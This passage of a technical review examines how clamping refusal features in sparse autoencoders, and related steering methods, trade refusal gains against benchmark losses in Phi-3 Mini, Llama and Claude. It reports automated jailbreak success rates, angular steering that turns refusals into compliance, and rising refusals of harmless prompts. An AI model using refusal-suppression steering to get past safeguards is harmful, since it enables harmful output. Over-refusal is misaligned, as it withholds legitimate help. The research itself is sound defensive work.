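The rise in GSM8K at low clamps is probably real. At a clamp of 1.0 the score was 5 points above the baseline, and the standard error of such a difference on 1,319 problems is about 1.5 points. Phi-3 Mini's score also rose when the researchers ran it with its SAE and no clamp. Perhaps a slight disturbance makes the model format its answers so that the scoring program can parse them more easily, but nobody has checked. A developer who measured only GSM8K would conclude that a clamp at 1.5 improved the model's capability,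 although MMLU had been falling since the first step.

Clamping Llama's other refusal feature, 22992, damaged the model's abilities in a different order. At a clamp of 3.0, MMLU was 57.61%, somewhat higher than with feature 28305, but TruthfulQA had fallen from 68.71% to 23.97%, compared with 60.25% for 28305. The effect on refusals was also uneven. Between no clamp and a clamp of 6.0, refusals of Wild Guard's harmful prompts rose from 59.81% to 91.38%, while refusals of XSTest's blunt harmful prompts fell from 96.00% to 84.50%. The two tests use different judges, and one may count a garbled answer as a refusal while the other counts it as compliance. Even so, an operator can't assume that raising the clamp on a refusal feature will increase refusals on every test.

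### Low clamps and automated attacks

The best trade-off in these experiments came from clamping two of Phi-3 Mini's refusal features, 20528 and 22373, at low values. The researchers held both features at the same value and tested the model against an automated attack, in which a program looks for ways past its refusals.

| Both features clamped to | Attack success | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
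| none | 53.75% | 68.80% | 82.50% |
| 4 | 13.00% | 65.79% | 84.46% |
| 5 | 8.00% | 64.22% | 83.70% |
| 6 | 3.25% | 61.67% | 81.65% |

At a clamp of 4, attack success fell by 41 points and the MMLU score by 3. When the researchers prepared the same attack on other models and tried it on Phi-3 Mini, success fell from 25.90% to 6.90%. But they prepared every attack without the clamp, so an attacker with access to the clamped model might do better. They also did not report how often the model refused harmless prompts at these settings, and such refusals were the side effect that rose fastest under the stronger clamps.

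Low clamps did almost nothing against a second kind of automated attack. The researchers clamped only feature 22373, and the attack succeeded 91.44% of the time without a clamp, 86.88% at 4, 70.30% at 8, 41.10% at 10 and 10.01% at 12. Success fell below half only at a clamp of 10, which had already lowered the MMLU score by 10 points. The researchers suspect that the first attack works by suppressing the model's refusal features, which even a weak clamp would prevent. If so, the clamp strength an operator needs depends on the attack, and raising the clamp on the same feature can reduce one attack's success much faster than another's.

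The benefit of using two features disappeared at high clamp values. With both clamped at 12, Phi-3 Mini refused 98.81% of harmful Wild Guard prompts, 3 points more than with feature 22373 alone. But it also refused 90.26% of the harmless ones. It solved 8.34% of GSM8K problems and scored 25.97% on MMLU, about what guessing would give.

### Twenty-nine features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic's bias study covers many more features than the study by O'Brien and colleagues, in a larger model, but in less detail. The researchers took 29 features, most of them related to social bias or politics, from the SAE with 34 million entries. They steered each feature at nine strengths between −20 and 20 and measured accuracy on MMLU at each strength. For all 29 features, accuracy was highest between −5 and 5, a range the researchers call the "sweet spot", and fell steeply outside it. They had not expected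 such different features to share this range.

The nine strengths tested span 40 units and are on average 5 apart, so the edges of the range are approximate. The scores are also noisy, because the researchers estimated accuracy by drawing ten answers per question instead of reading the model's probabilities directly. On the full MMLU test, with about 14,000 questions, this sampling would add only about a tenth of a point of noise to the average. The researchers saw fluctuations, especially near zero, and said larger samples would have cost too much, which suggests they used far fewer questions. The study is good evidence of a steep drop at high strengths, but it can't rule out a loss of a point or two inside the range.

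The full list of features in *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus, 2024) includes one labelled "Refusal, denial, inability" and a general safety feature. Steering a refusal feature in Claude 3 Sonnet therefore left general knowledge (MMLU) roughly intact up to a strength of 5, and medical question answering (PubMedQA) over much the same range. The tests also covered social bias and political opinions, but they did not measure how much more the model refused, so the capability lost for a given increase in refusals can't be compared with the loss in Phi-3 Mini and Llama.

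Other behaviour did change inside the range, so an unchanged MMLU score doesn't mean that the model behaves as before. Steering a feature for awareness of gender bias from −5 to 5 raised the model's score for gender bias by 10% and its score for age bias by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature about immigrants taking jobs changed it by only 3.9%. Some changes were useful. A feature for multiple perspectives lowered the overall bias score by about 3% at a strength of 5 without reducing accuracy on the bias test, though a similar feature for neutrality reduced accuracy slightly.

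In the appendix, Durmus also gives three of the model's answers to a request to complete the sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and". Unsteered, the model offered several completions, some with "she" and some with "he". With the gender-bias feature clamped at 5, it gave one completion, with "she", and added remarks on why people expect nurses to be women. At 12, it left out the nurse and discussed the shortage of men in elementary teaching, though most of the sentences were still grammatical.

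### An Eiffel Tower in Llama

The usable range was much narrower in an attempt to recreate Golden Gate Claude in Llama 3.1 8B. The attempt used a feature for the Eiffel Tower in layer 15 of the model's 32 layers. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for mentioning the tower, following the instruction and fluency. Low strengths had no effect. At about half the typical length of the residual stream vector in that layer, the model began to mention the tower, but its ratings for following the instruction and fluency dropped abruptly. At higher strengths, it stopped mentioning the tower and wrote strings such as "E E E E".

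The best strength was about twice the feature's highest observed value, well below the five to ten times that worked in Claude 3 Sonnet. Even at the best strength, ratings over 400 prompts averaged 1.03 for mentioning the tower, 1.35 for following the instruction and 0.78 for fluency. A larger model may tolerate more steering, or Sonnet's bridge feature may have been unusually good, but one experiment isn't enough to tell which.

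No single clamp strength suited every prompt. At a strength of 8, the model described itself as a large metal structure when asked who it was, but ignored the tower when asked for business ideas. At 11, it mentioned the tower clearly in its business ideas, but produced repetitive gibberish when asked who it was. Averaging over prompts therefore hides that the clamp has too little effect on some prompts and causes a breakdown on others, and it makes the curve look smoother than the behaviour any one user sees.

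These first runs used addition. Clamping the feature at the same strength made the model mention the tower more often without lowering the other two ratings. Wu and colleagues, however, had found clamping less effective than addition in Gemma models. Using eight Eiffel Tower features together helped only slightly, possibly because they were largely duplicates.

### What theory predicts about the curve

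Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, derive the shape of these curves for a simplified language model. Their model assigns each context a vector, from which a single linear step computes a score for every possible next token, and it has learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly. The steering vector $v$ is the usual difference of means, here for some target concept. Because the last step is linear, adding $\alpha v$ to a context's vector multiplies each token's probability by an exponential factor and rescales the results to sum to one:

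$$p_\alpha(z) = \frac{p(z)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_{z'} p(z')\,e^{\alpha M(z')}}$$

Here $M(z)$ is the token's log-odds: the average of $\log p(z)$ over the contexts with the concept, minus its average over the contexts without it. Tokens typical of the concept have high values. Differentiating the formula gives

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\log p_\alpha(z) = M(z) - \sum_{z'} p_\alpha(z')\,M(z')$$

so a token becomes more likely as long as its log-odds are above the current average. The average itself rises with $\alpha$, as probability moves to tokens with high log-odds, and in time it overtakes all but the highest.

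Suppose a reply can begin with an answer, a caveat or an apology. Their probabilities are 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and their log-odds are 0, 1 and 2.

| Strength $\alpha$ | Answer | Caveat | Apology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.84 |

As the strength increases, the caveat becomes more likely, peaks near 2.25, and is then replaced by the apology. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the probability of most tokens rises and then falls in this way, and that tokens belonging to the target concept peak later than the others. There is therefore a range of strengths in which the concept is common but several different words are still likely. The strength at which a token peaks depends on the context, which fits the Eiffel Tower model's uneven response to its prompts.

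Added up over all its tokens, the target concept follows an S-shaped curve: its probability rises, then levels off. For the damage, the researchers use cross-entropy, which is the logarithm of perplexity. Near zero strength, it increases by

$$\Delta \mathrm{CE}(\alpha) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,V\,\alpha^2$$

where $V$ is the variance of the log-odds under the model's own predictions, averaged over contexts. There is no term in $\alpha$ alone because a perfectly trained model is already at the minimum of its cross-entropy, where the slope is zero. The target effect, by contrast, has a positive slope from the start. A little steering therefore costs almost nothing per unit of effect, and the price rises as the damage accelerates and the benefit levels off.

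Llama's exchange rates follow this pattern, and in the middle of the range the loss is even roughly quadratic. Clamping feature 28305 to 1.0 lowered MMLU by 1.11 points. If the loss quadruples whenever the strength doubles, it should be 4.44 points at 2.0 and 17.8 at 4.0. The measured losses were 4.57 and 27.9. The match at 2.0 may be partly luck, since the theory concerns cross-entropy and difference-of-means vectors, not multiple-choice accuracy and SAE features. GSM8K losses don't fit a quadratic at all. A small shift in probabilities often leaves the model's chosen token unchanged, but once shifts are large enough to change it, errors compound, and a smooth rise in cross-entropy can produce a sudden drop in the score.

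At very high strengths, a real transformer's cross-entropy levels off below the quadratic. Most layers rescale the stream to a standard length before they read it, so when $\alpha v$ is much larger than everything else in the stream, only its direction survives. The model then makes the same predictions whatever the prompt, and a stronger clamp has no prompt information left to remove. This would explain the endlessly repeated tokens that Templeton and colleagues saw at 100 times a feature's maximum.

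*ScopeSAE* (2026) reports figures that seem to fall between these two regimes. Doubling the steering strength from 10 to 20 raised perplexity from about 1.4 times the unsteered level to 2.3 times. The increase in cross-entropy over the unsteered model grew about 2.5-fold, whereas the quadratic would predict 4-fold. At the higher strength, the steered model's most likely next token matched the original's less than 62% of the time.

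Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested their predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer network to models with 8 billion parameters, and on twelve concepts such as joy, lying and medicine. On a million tokens of web text, cross-entropy rose in every model as steering strength moved away from zero in either direction, then levelled off at high strengths. MMLU accuracy also fell as the strength of a vector for "evil" increased. The S-shaped curve for the target concept appeared less reliably, especially when they steered early layers. In one small Gemma model, "evil" seemed to rise, dip and rise again, but the first rise came largely from words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judging model had misclassified as evil. Stricter instructions to the judging model removed most of that rise.

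### Studies that found small losses

Li and colleagues reported much less damage to capability. They added steering vectors for traits such as sycophancy to six open models, at up to 1.5 times the average difference between contrasting answers. This changed the success rate of simple attacks by as much as 57 points. They tested three of the vectors at strengths of −1.5 and 1.5 on MMLU and TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, and described performance as virtually unchanged.

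| Model | MMLU, unsteered | MMLU, range over six steered runs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 59.6% | 51.1–56.0% |
| Gemma 7B | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 66.6% | 66.5–67.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 46.1% | 42.9–58.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 78.2% | 75.0–78.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 82.7% | 81.1–81.4% |

The 3B, 14B and 32B Qwen models fit that description, losing at most 3.2 points. Llama lost between 3.6 and 8.5 points in all six runs, so the description doesn't fit it. Gemma's unsteered score was already below the 25% expected from guessing, so the test couldn't have detected any damage to it. The 7B Qwen model scored 20 points below the smaller Qwen model without steering and gained up to 12 points with it. A problem with the answer format would explain both results, and would make the 7B model's scores useless as a measure of knowledge.

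On TriviaQA, each of the four Qwen models had the same score, to a tenth of a percentage point, in its unsteered run and all six steered runs. Even a harmless intervention would normally change a few answers from right to wrong and a few from wrong to right, so the steering may not have been active in these 24 steered runs. Llama and Gemma did show small losses on TriviaQA, of up to 3.7 and 1.1 points respectively.

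Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, offer stronger evidence that the form of the intervention matters. They rotate activations instead of adding to them. The method picks a plane through the activation space that contains a refusal direction, takes the part of each activation that lies in the plane, and turns it to a chosen angle without altering its length:

$$h' = h - h_P + \lVert h_P \rVert\, u_\theta$$

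Here $h$ is the input activation to a block, $h_P$ is the part of $h$ in the plane, and $u_\theta$ is a unit vector at angle $\theta$. A rotation can move an activation by at most twice the length of $h_P$. If $h_P$ is a tenth as long as $h$, the relative strength can't exceed 0.20 at any angle, whereas a clamp has no such limit. But Vu and Nguyen apply the rotation before every attention and feed-forward block, so many small changes can add up.

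The tests covered six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using steering angles at every 10 degrees around a full circle. Changing the angle moved most of the models between refusing harmful requests and complying with them. Scores on six benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, mostly stayed near the unsteered level and sometimes exceeded it. The exception was Qwen2.5-3B, which did worse on all the benchmarks between 160 and 280 degrees.

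Each benchmark had only 100 questions. For a model that gets 70% right, a random sample of that size has a standard error of 4.6 points. The makers of these short tests chose questions that represent the full versions, so the error is probably smaller, but a loss of 2 or 3 points could still go unnoticed. A loss as large as Phi-3 Mini's 47 points on GSM8K would be obvious, so Vu and Nguyen's results rule out a collapse in five of the six models.

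Part of the reason is that their main method rotates an activation only if it already points towards refusal. Activations on harmless prompts, such as benchmark questions, tend to point the other way, so the method may have changed few of them. When Vu and Nguyen rotated every activation, the models with 7 billion parameters or more still wrote coherent text, but the two 3B models often produced incoherent text across a wide range of angles, with stray refusals in other languages. Phi-3 Mini, at 3.8 billion parameters, is close in size to the models that rotation also disrupted.

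The study also provides little evidence about what is lost when steering increases refusals. Without steering, the models gave almost no harmful answers to the 104 test requests, so steering towards refusal could hardly reduce them further. The large changes were away from refusal.

### Method, strength or tests

Steering with SAE features may not be inherently more damaging to capability than using steering vectors. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) used both to change models' answers to a questionnaire on moral values, and ran the same 2,000 MMLU questions at every strength. It reports that both methods preserved capability across the strengths tested. The study steered opinions rather than refusals and relied on MMLU, but its results are evidence against the idea that any use of an SAE feature greatly reduces capability.

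The choice of which tokens to steer can make a larger difference. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) compares a new SAE method with an earlier one. With steering on only the last token of the prompt, the two did about equally well on MMLU. With steering on all tokens, the model kept most of its ability under the new method, but under the earlier method's best settings it printed fragments of web addresses instead of answers. O'Brien and colleagues clamped features at every token, which may account for some of their losses. It can't account for all of them, because Li and colleagues steered all prompt tokens and mostly found much smaller losses.

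Differences in strength explain more of the disagreement. At low strengths, the studies largely agree. Llama 3.1 8B lost 2.4 points of MMLU with its refusal feature set to 1.5, Claude 3 Sonnet showed no large loss up to 5, and most of the usable results from Li and colleagues show losses of a few points. The severe losses occurred at higher strengths, where O'Brien and colleagues tried to gain the last few points of refusal. Li and colleagues stopped at 1.5 times the natural difference, and the rotation has a built-in limit.

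But the tests also understate the damage in studies that reported mild losses. Li and colleagues measured recall and multiple-choice knowledge, as did Anthropic. In Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU alone would have missed most of the damage that the stronger clamps did to reasoning. Vu and Nguyen included GSM8K and found no general collapse, so rotation may well damage reasoning less than a clamp does. To confirm that, someone would have to apply a clamp, a vector and a rotation to the same model, adjust each until it produced the same increase in refusals, and run the full tests on all three.

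## Why unrelated abilities suffer, and choosing a feature that does less damage

O'Brien and colleagues found that clamping feature 22373 at 12 cut Phi-3 Mini's MMLU score by almost half, even though the model refused none of the questions. Accuracy fell in all 57 subjects, whether or not they involved sensitive material.

### What the wrong answers look like

The drops range from 5 points in college mathematics to 54 in high school world history. Part of this spread comes from differences in the model's scores without the clamp. Guessing scores about 25%, so a model that scores 35% without a clamp has only about 10 points to lose. The last column gives each loss as a share of the model's original lead over guessing.

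| MMLU subject | No clamp | Clamp at 12 | Share of lead lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school European history | 76.97% | 24.85% | 100% |
| Professional medicine | 73.53% | 26.10% | 98% |
| High school world history | 81.43% | 27.00% | 96% |
| Elementary mathematics | 50.79% | 37.30% | 52% |
| College mathematics | 35.00% | 30.00% | 50% |
| Miscellaneous | 79.57% | 57.09% | 41% |
| Anatomy | 62.96% | 50.37% | 33% |

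College mathematics had the smallest drop in points, but the model still lost half of its lead over random guessing, a rough figure because the subject has only 100 questions. In history and medicine it lost nearly all of its lead. MMLU's history questions usually include a passage to read, and its professional medicine questions a long case description, whereas anatomy questions are short. Perhaps the damage builds up over a long prompt, because the clamp alters every token. Nobody has tested this explanation, however, and the model also fell to about 25% in econometrics and accounting, where the questions tend to be shorter.

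The clamped model also chose the letter C far more often than any other. The correct answers are spread almost evenly over the four letters, so a model that always answered C would score about 25%. O'Brien and colleagues print two of the clamped model's answers, one to a question about the name for kidney stones and one to a question about depression in older adults. Both were a bare C, although the solved examples in the prompt put the word "ANSWER" before the letter. The kidney stone answer was correct, but it may have been luck. An evaluator can check for a bias toward one letter by counting how often the model picks each letter, or by rerunning the test with the options in another order.

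The clamped model made a different kind of error on the word problems. In one problem, a building has 15 floors with 8 units each, and three quarters of the units are occupied. The task is to find how many are empty. The correct answer is 30, but the clamped model answered 270, more than twice the building's 120 units.

### A philosophy feature as a control

O'Brien and colleagues concluded that the losses in benchmark accuracy reflect a limitation of feature steering in general, not a trade-off between safety and capability. To test whether pushing a model towards caution makes it worse at everything else, they clamped feature 216, which makes Phi-3 Mini talk about Western philosophy. Accuracy could fall even further than it did with the refusal feature.

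The sampled answers were mostly fluent but often useless. A request for the email address of the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles produced the claim that the "artist and philosopher Alan Turing" had created them. A question about how to cancel a mobile subscription produced a discussion of Kant and the self that exists beyond appearances. The answer about the location of the United Nations headquarters was correct.

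The control is imperfect in three ways. When a model drifts into Kant halfway through a word problem, the target behaviour itself causes the failure, whereas the refusal clamp harmed benchmark performance without producing a single refusal. The philosophy feature also fired while Phi-3 Mini was refusing a harmful request, so it may not be wholly separate from refusal. And the same raw clamp value can be a much stronger intervention for one feature than for another. The experiment shows that clamping a feature with no obvious link to safety can do at least as much damage as clamping the refusal feature, but it can't show how the two kinds of feature compare on average.

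### Multiplying the feature instead of fixing it

Another possibility is that the model uses the refusal feature on ordinary text too, in small amounts. If so, fixing it at a high value would overwrite something useful. O'Brien and colleagues looked for such small activations in their multiplication experiment.

| Factor for feature 22373 | Harmful XSTest prompts refused | Harmless XSTest prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
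|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 90.50% | 21.60% | 68.80% | 82.50% |
| 100 | 90.50% | 32.80% | 67.73% | 82.41% |
| 250 | 88.50% | 55.60% | 43.70% | 43.70% |
| 500 | 91.50% | 74.00% | 1.80% | 31.08% |
| 1,000 | 93.00% | 73.20% | 0.26% | 18.80% |

The feature activations that multiplication amplified may have been tiny. An activation of 0.05 multiplied by 250 is 12.5, slightly above the strongest clamp. The two identical scores at a factor of 250 may be a copying error.

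The researchers also describe multiplying the feature's pre-activation, the number that the encoder computes before the top-k step. Their SAE keeps only 32 values per token, so it would usually discard a value of 0.05, but multiplication could raise that value into the top 32. The result is therefore good evidence that the encoder computes a small nonzero value on harmless text, but much weaker evidence that the model uses the feature there.

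Multiplication was no more selective than clamping. It more than tripled refusals of XSTest's harmless prompts but hardly changed refusals of its harmful ones. At a factor of 1,000, almost no MMLU reply contained a usable answer letter, whereas the clamped model still gave letters but chose C too often.

### Overlapping directions

A geometric account fits these results better, though it is harder to test. The SAE for Phi-3 Mini has 24,576 feature directions, each of length one, in a space of 3,072 dimensions, so they can't all be perpendicular. If the directions were random, two of them would typically have a cosine of about $\pm 1/\sqrt{3072} \approx \pm 0.018$. Pushing the stream 12 units along one direction would then move it by about 0.2 units along a typical other direction, and by more than 0.43 units along roughly 1,100 of them.

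Some real feature directions overlap much more than random ones would. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) measured how close features are to their nearest neighbours in SAEs for four models. The average absolute cosine similarity ranged from 0.18 in Gemma-2-2B to 0.39 in GPT-2 small. At 0.39, a push of 12 units along one feature moves the residual stream 4.7 units along its neighbour.

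What matters for the model's answers is how later layers respond. Let $h$ be the stream at the steered layer and $\phi_j(h)$ the value that some feature $j$ takes in a later layer. Duan considers adding $\alpha$ units of the direction $d_f$ and approximates the change in feature $j$ by its first-order term:

$$\Delta u_j = \phi_j(h + \alpha d_f) - \phi_j(h) \approx \alpha\, \nabla\phi_j(h) \cdot d_f$$

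The gradient $\nabla\phi_j(h)$ points in the direction to which feature $j$ is most sensitive. If it overlaps with $d_f$, the push moves feature $j$, even if features $f$ and $j$ are unrelated in meaning. A direction that overlaps with the gradients of many later features will disturb those features. The gradient also depends on $h$, which varies with the text, so the same push can have different effects on different prompts.

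The approximation holds only for small pushes, and strong clamps add at least two further effects. One comes from the rescaling that most layers apply to the stream. If a push is perpendicular to the stream and has relative strength $\rho$, rescaling shrinks the stream's original contents to $1/\sqrt{1+\rho^2}$ of their size. That is 96% at $\rho = 0.3$, 71% at $\rho = 1$, and 45% at $\rho = 2$. A strong push therefore weakens all the other information in the stream, including the numbers in a word problem.

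Clamping can also give the later layers inputs unlike those they were trained on. During training, they only received streams that the earlier layers produced from real text. Holding a refusal feature at 12 throughout a question about rivers, without the features that normally fire alongside it, creates a combination that may never have occurred in training, in which case nothing in training determined how the later layers should respond to it.

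How much of this explains the benchmark losses is still conjecture. The overlaps have been measured and the rescaling is part of the model's design, but Duan presents the formula only as a motivation for choosing what to measure, and O'Brien and colleagues offer no mechanism. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* reports that as steering strength increased in two small Qwen3 models, refusals of harmful requests rose, peaked, and then fell to almost nothing. The paper attributes the fall to steering that disturbed the models' representations enough to disrupt their reasoning, but it did not test reasoning. Steering the same models with a randomly chosen feature also nearly eliminated refusals, which suggests general disruption.

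A direct test would be to record which later features a clamp changes while the model works on GSM8K problems, then restore those features to their normal values with the clamp still on. If accuracy recovered, the disturbance of those features would be the likely cause of the drop. If it didn't, the refusal feature may itself contribute to arithmetic, or the SAE may not capture whatever the clamp is damaging.

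### Comparing features at the same refusal rate

Features for the same behaviour can differ greatly in how much clamping them damages unrelated abilities. In the clearest example, two clamps on Llama 3.1 8B happened to produce exactly the same refusal rate on Wild Guard's harmful prompts.

| Llama 3.1 8B | No clamp | Feature 22992 at 2.5 | Feature 28305 at 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful Wild Guard prompts refused | 59.81% | 76.53% | 76.53% |
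| Harmless Wild Guard prompts refused | 3.07% | 7.94% | 8.47% |
| MMLU | 67.95% | 62.00% | 63.38% |
| TruthfulQA | 68.71% | 52.82% | 67.26% |
| GSM8K | 78.85% | 38.89% | 76.57% |

Clamping feature 22992 lowered the model's GSM8K score by 40 points, while clamping feature 28305 lowered it by 2, even though the two clamps gave nearly the same results on refusals and MMLU. Both features came from the same SAE and the same selection procedure, so a developer who stopped at the first feature that worked could easily have picked the more damaging one.

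O'Brien and colleagues published their whole search for a feature to clamp in Phi-3 Mini. They gave the model one prompt, a request for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail, and found 52 features that fired on at least two tokens of its refusal. They clamped each feature to 12 and ran the model on 250 Wild Guard prompts. Judging from the reported percentages, about 113 of the prompts were harmful.

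Without a clamp, the model refused 58% of the harmful prompts in this sample and 6% of the harmless ones. Clamping feature 22373 raised these rates to 97% and 65%, while clamping feature 20528 raised them to 84% and 18%. The researchers chose 22373 for their main experiments because it raised refusals the most. If they had ranked the candidates by the gap between the two rates, 20528 would have come first, with a gap of 67 points, and 22373 would have been among the bottom five, with a gap of 32.

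With both features clamped at 12, feature 20528 lowered scores on the full tests far less than feature 22373 did, but it also had a weaker intended effect. A fairer comparison is between feature 20528 at 12 and feature 22373 at 10, where the MMLU scores are close.

| Phi-3 Mini | No clamp | Feature 20528 at 12 | Feature 22373 at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful Wild Guard prompts refused | 58.33% | 79.10% | 90.65% |
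| Harmless Wild Guard prompts refused | 6.03% | 19.47% | 40.63% |
| MMLU | 68.80% | 57.51% | 58.62% |
| TruthfulQA | 65.00% | 55.21% | 60.11% |
| GSM8K | 82.50% | 76.88% | 69.98% |

Neither feature is better on every measure. Feature 22373 lowers MMLU about as much as feature 20528, but it adds 12 more points of refusals on harmful prompts and does less harm on TruthfulQA. However, it also makes the model refuse twice as many harmless prompts and solve fewer word problems. An operator whose users mostly send harmless requests would probably prefer 20528. The search could not have revealed these differences, because it measured only refusals. Testing each candidate on a hundred word problems would have added 5,200 answers to the 13,000 that the search already required, and would have detected a loss as large as the one from feature 22992 in Llama.

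### Why firing doesn't predict the effect

All 52 candidate features fired during a refusal, but clamping only nine raised the refusal rate on harmful prompts by 2 percentage points or more. Clamping many of the others lowered it. With feature 5565 clamped, the model refused 35% of the harmful prompts, 23 percentage points less than with no clamp.

A feature's encoder weights determine when it fires, but the effect of clamping it depends on its decoder direction and the later layers. SAE training includes no test of whether pushing along that direction produces the behaviour on which the feature fires. For example, a feature may fire during a refusal because it tracks weapons, apologies or the start of a reply, none of which necessarily causes the model to refuse.

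Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, found many such mismatches when they repeated Anthropic's feature work on Llama 3.1 8B. They used public SAEs with about 32,000 features in each of the model's 32 layers, and feature descriptions written by another language model from texts on which each feature fires. The basic results held up. For example, a coffee feature in layer 18 fired on coffee terms in English, German and Japanese, and steering with it changed the drink the model named as its favourite from a margarita to coffee.

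Other features did not match their descriptions. One that supposedly marked references to coffee fired on the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it and gave the model a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". A feature for exposure to hazards also fired on photographic exposure, and suppressing it removed the word "exposure" from a passage about camera settings.

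Sometimes a feature's description fitted the texts it fired on but not the effect of steering with it. A tennis feature changed the model's stated favourite sport from baseball to soccer at a strength of 1, and to tennis only at a strength of 2. A pigeon feature changed the model's example of a bird from a hummingbird to an American robin, and the example was still a robin at strengths of 2, 5 and 10. Three features in different layers were all described as "references to coffee", but they fired on different words and changed the output in different ways.

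These are selected examples, so they don't show how common the mismatches are, and Ronge and colleagues ran no benchmarks to measure how much the mismatches reduce capability. They did find that some features with narrow descriptions are active on nearly all tokens. One feature for climate change was active on 97% of them, so clamping it to zero would change how the model processes almost every token, whatever the topic.

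Other features reach very high values on the marker that opens every text. A feature for monetary values reached 156 there, far above its values on ordinary words. Clamping it to 10 at every token would subtract 146 units at the first token, which can affect all later tokens. The maximum is also useless as a unit of clamping strength for such a feature, since five times the maximum would be 780. Before clamping a feature, a developer should check how often it fires on ordinary text and find its maximum excluding the opening marker.

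Selecting features by their effect on the output avoids relying on descriptions. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue for this in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*. Ronge and colleagues cite supporting evidence from Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet, in which Templeton and colleagues switched features off one at a time and measured how the model's predictions changed. A low-compute estimate of each feature's influence on the output tracked these changes much better than how strongly the feature fired.

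The simplest measure of a feature's output effect needs no text at all. Multiplying the direction $d_f$ by the matrix $W_U$, with which the model turns its final stream into a score for every token, gives

$$r_f = d_f W_U$$

The vector $r_f$ lists how much each token's score would change if the feature's direction reached the end of the model unaltered. A refusal feature should raise the scores of tokens such as "sorry" and "cannot". The measure is likely to work better in late layers than in early ones. O'Brien and colleagues clamped features after the sixth of Phi-3 Mini's 32 layers, so most of the network could still transform the change before it reached the output. For a feature in such an early layer, a developer has to run the clamped model and read what it writes.

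### Predicting side effects in advance

Testing every feature in an SAE this way would take far too long, so Duan asked whether statistics that are quick to compute could identify the features with fewer side effects. The study covers 300 features in each of four models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each feature, Duan added one unit of its direction at the last token of short Wikipedia passages and measured two properties.

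Stability is the consistency of the feature's effect from one passage to the next. If $\Delta\ell_i$ is the change in the scores for all possible next tokens on passage $i$, and $\overline{\Delta\ell}$ is the average change over $n$ passages, then

$$S_f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \cos\big(\Delta\ell_i,\ \overline{\Delta\ell}\big)$$

A value of 1 means the feature always pushes the output in the same direction, and a value near 0 means its effects on different passages are almost unrelated. A second version ignores the sign of each cosine, so opposite pushes along the same line also count as consistent.

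Collateral spread is the disturbance of other features when one is clamped. Duan measured it by counting how many features in a later layer changed by more than 0.05. To compare features, Duan divided this count by the average size of the change in the output, because otherwise a feature that did nothing would get the best score.

The predictors came from the SAE and from runs of the model without steering. They included the lengths of each feature's encoder and decoder vectors, its closeness to neighbouring features, how often it fires, which features fire with it, and its direct effect $r_f$ on token scores. Duan fitted a linear model on four fifths of the features and tested its predictions on the rest. The table gives the rank correlations between predicted and measured values.

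| Model | Stability | Number of later features moved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.63 |

How often a feature fires predicted almost nothing alone, with correlations between −0.05 and 0.14. The full set of statistics did much better, but the best single statistic varied by model. In GPT-2, features with close neighbours moved more features in the later layer, which fits the geometric account. In Pythia and Llama, the size of the direct effect on token scores was the better predictor, and in Pythia the geometric statistics alone barely predicted the number of features moved. Overlap between directions evidently matters in some SAEs, but it does not predict side effects in general.

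Duan then used the predictions to choose among features left out of the fitting. The study compared 25 to 32 features predicted to steer cleanly with an equal number predicted not to, using new passages. Stability here is the version that ignores sign.

| Model | Stability, predicted clean | Stability, predicted messy | Collateral per unit of effect, predicted clean | Collateral per unit of effect, predicted messy |
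|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610 | 0.538 | 3.49 | 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 | 0.803 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.174 | 0.214 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.21 | 0.28 |

The features chosen as clean were significantly better on both measures only in GPT-2, and the collateral result there was not significant under the strictest correction for multiple tests. In Pythia they were more stable but caused about as much collateral change. In Llama they caused a quarter less collateral change but were no more stable. The results were worst in Gemma, where the sign-free version of stability was unpredictable from the start (a correlation of 0.03). The features chosen as clean were slightly less stable there, and their advantage in collateral change was statistically significant but only 4%.

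The pushes in this study were also very small. In the three smaller models, the average KL divergence between steered and unsteered predictions was about 0.007 or less, so the model's next word would rarely have changed. When Duan doubled the push in GPT-2, the clean features stayed more stable but no longer caused significantly less collateral change than the others. The refusal clamps that sharply lowered GSM8K scores must have disturbed the model far more.

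A change in a later feature also doesn't mean the model will answer wrongly. Duan ran no benchmarks, and many of the features that changed may not have affected what the model wrote next. For now, the method could shorten a list of candidates with little work, but the remaining candidates would still need to be tested.

### Whether larger SAEs help

O'Brien and colleagues used a fairly small SAE and suggested that a larger one, with more specific features, might allow more precise steering. For example, a feature for refusing requests about weapons might overlap less with arithmetic than a general refusal feature.

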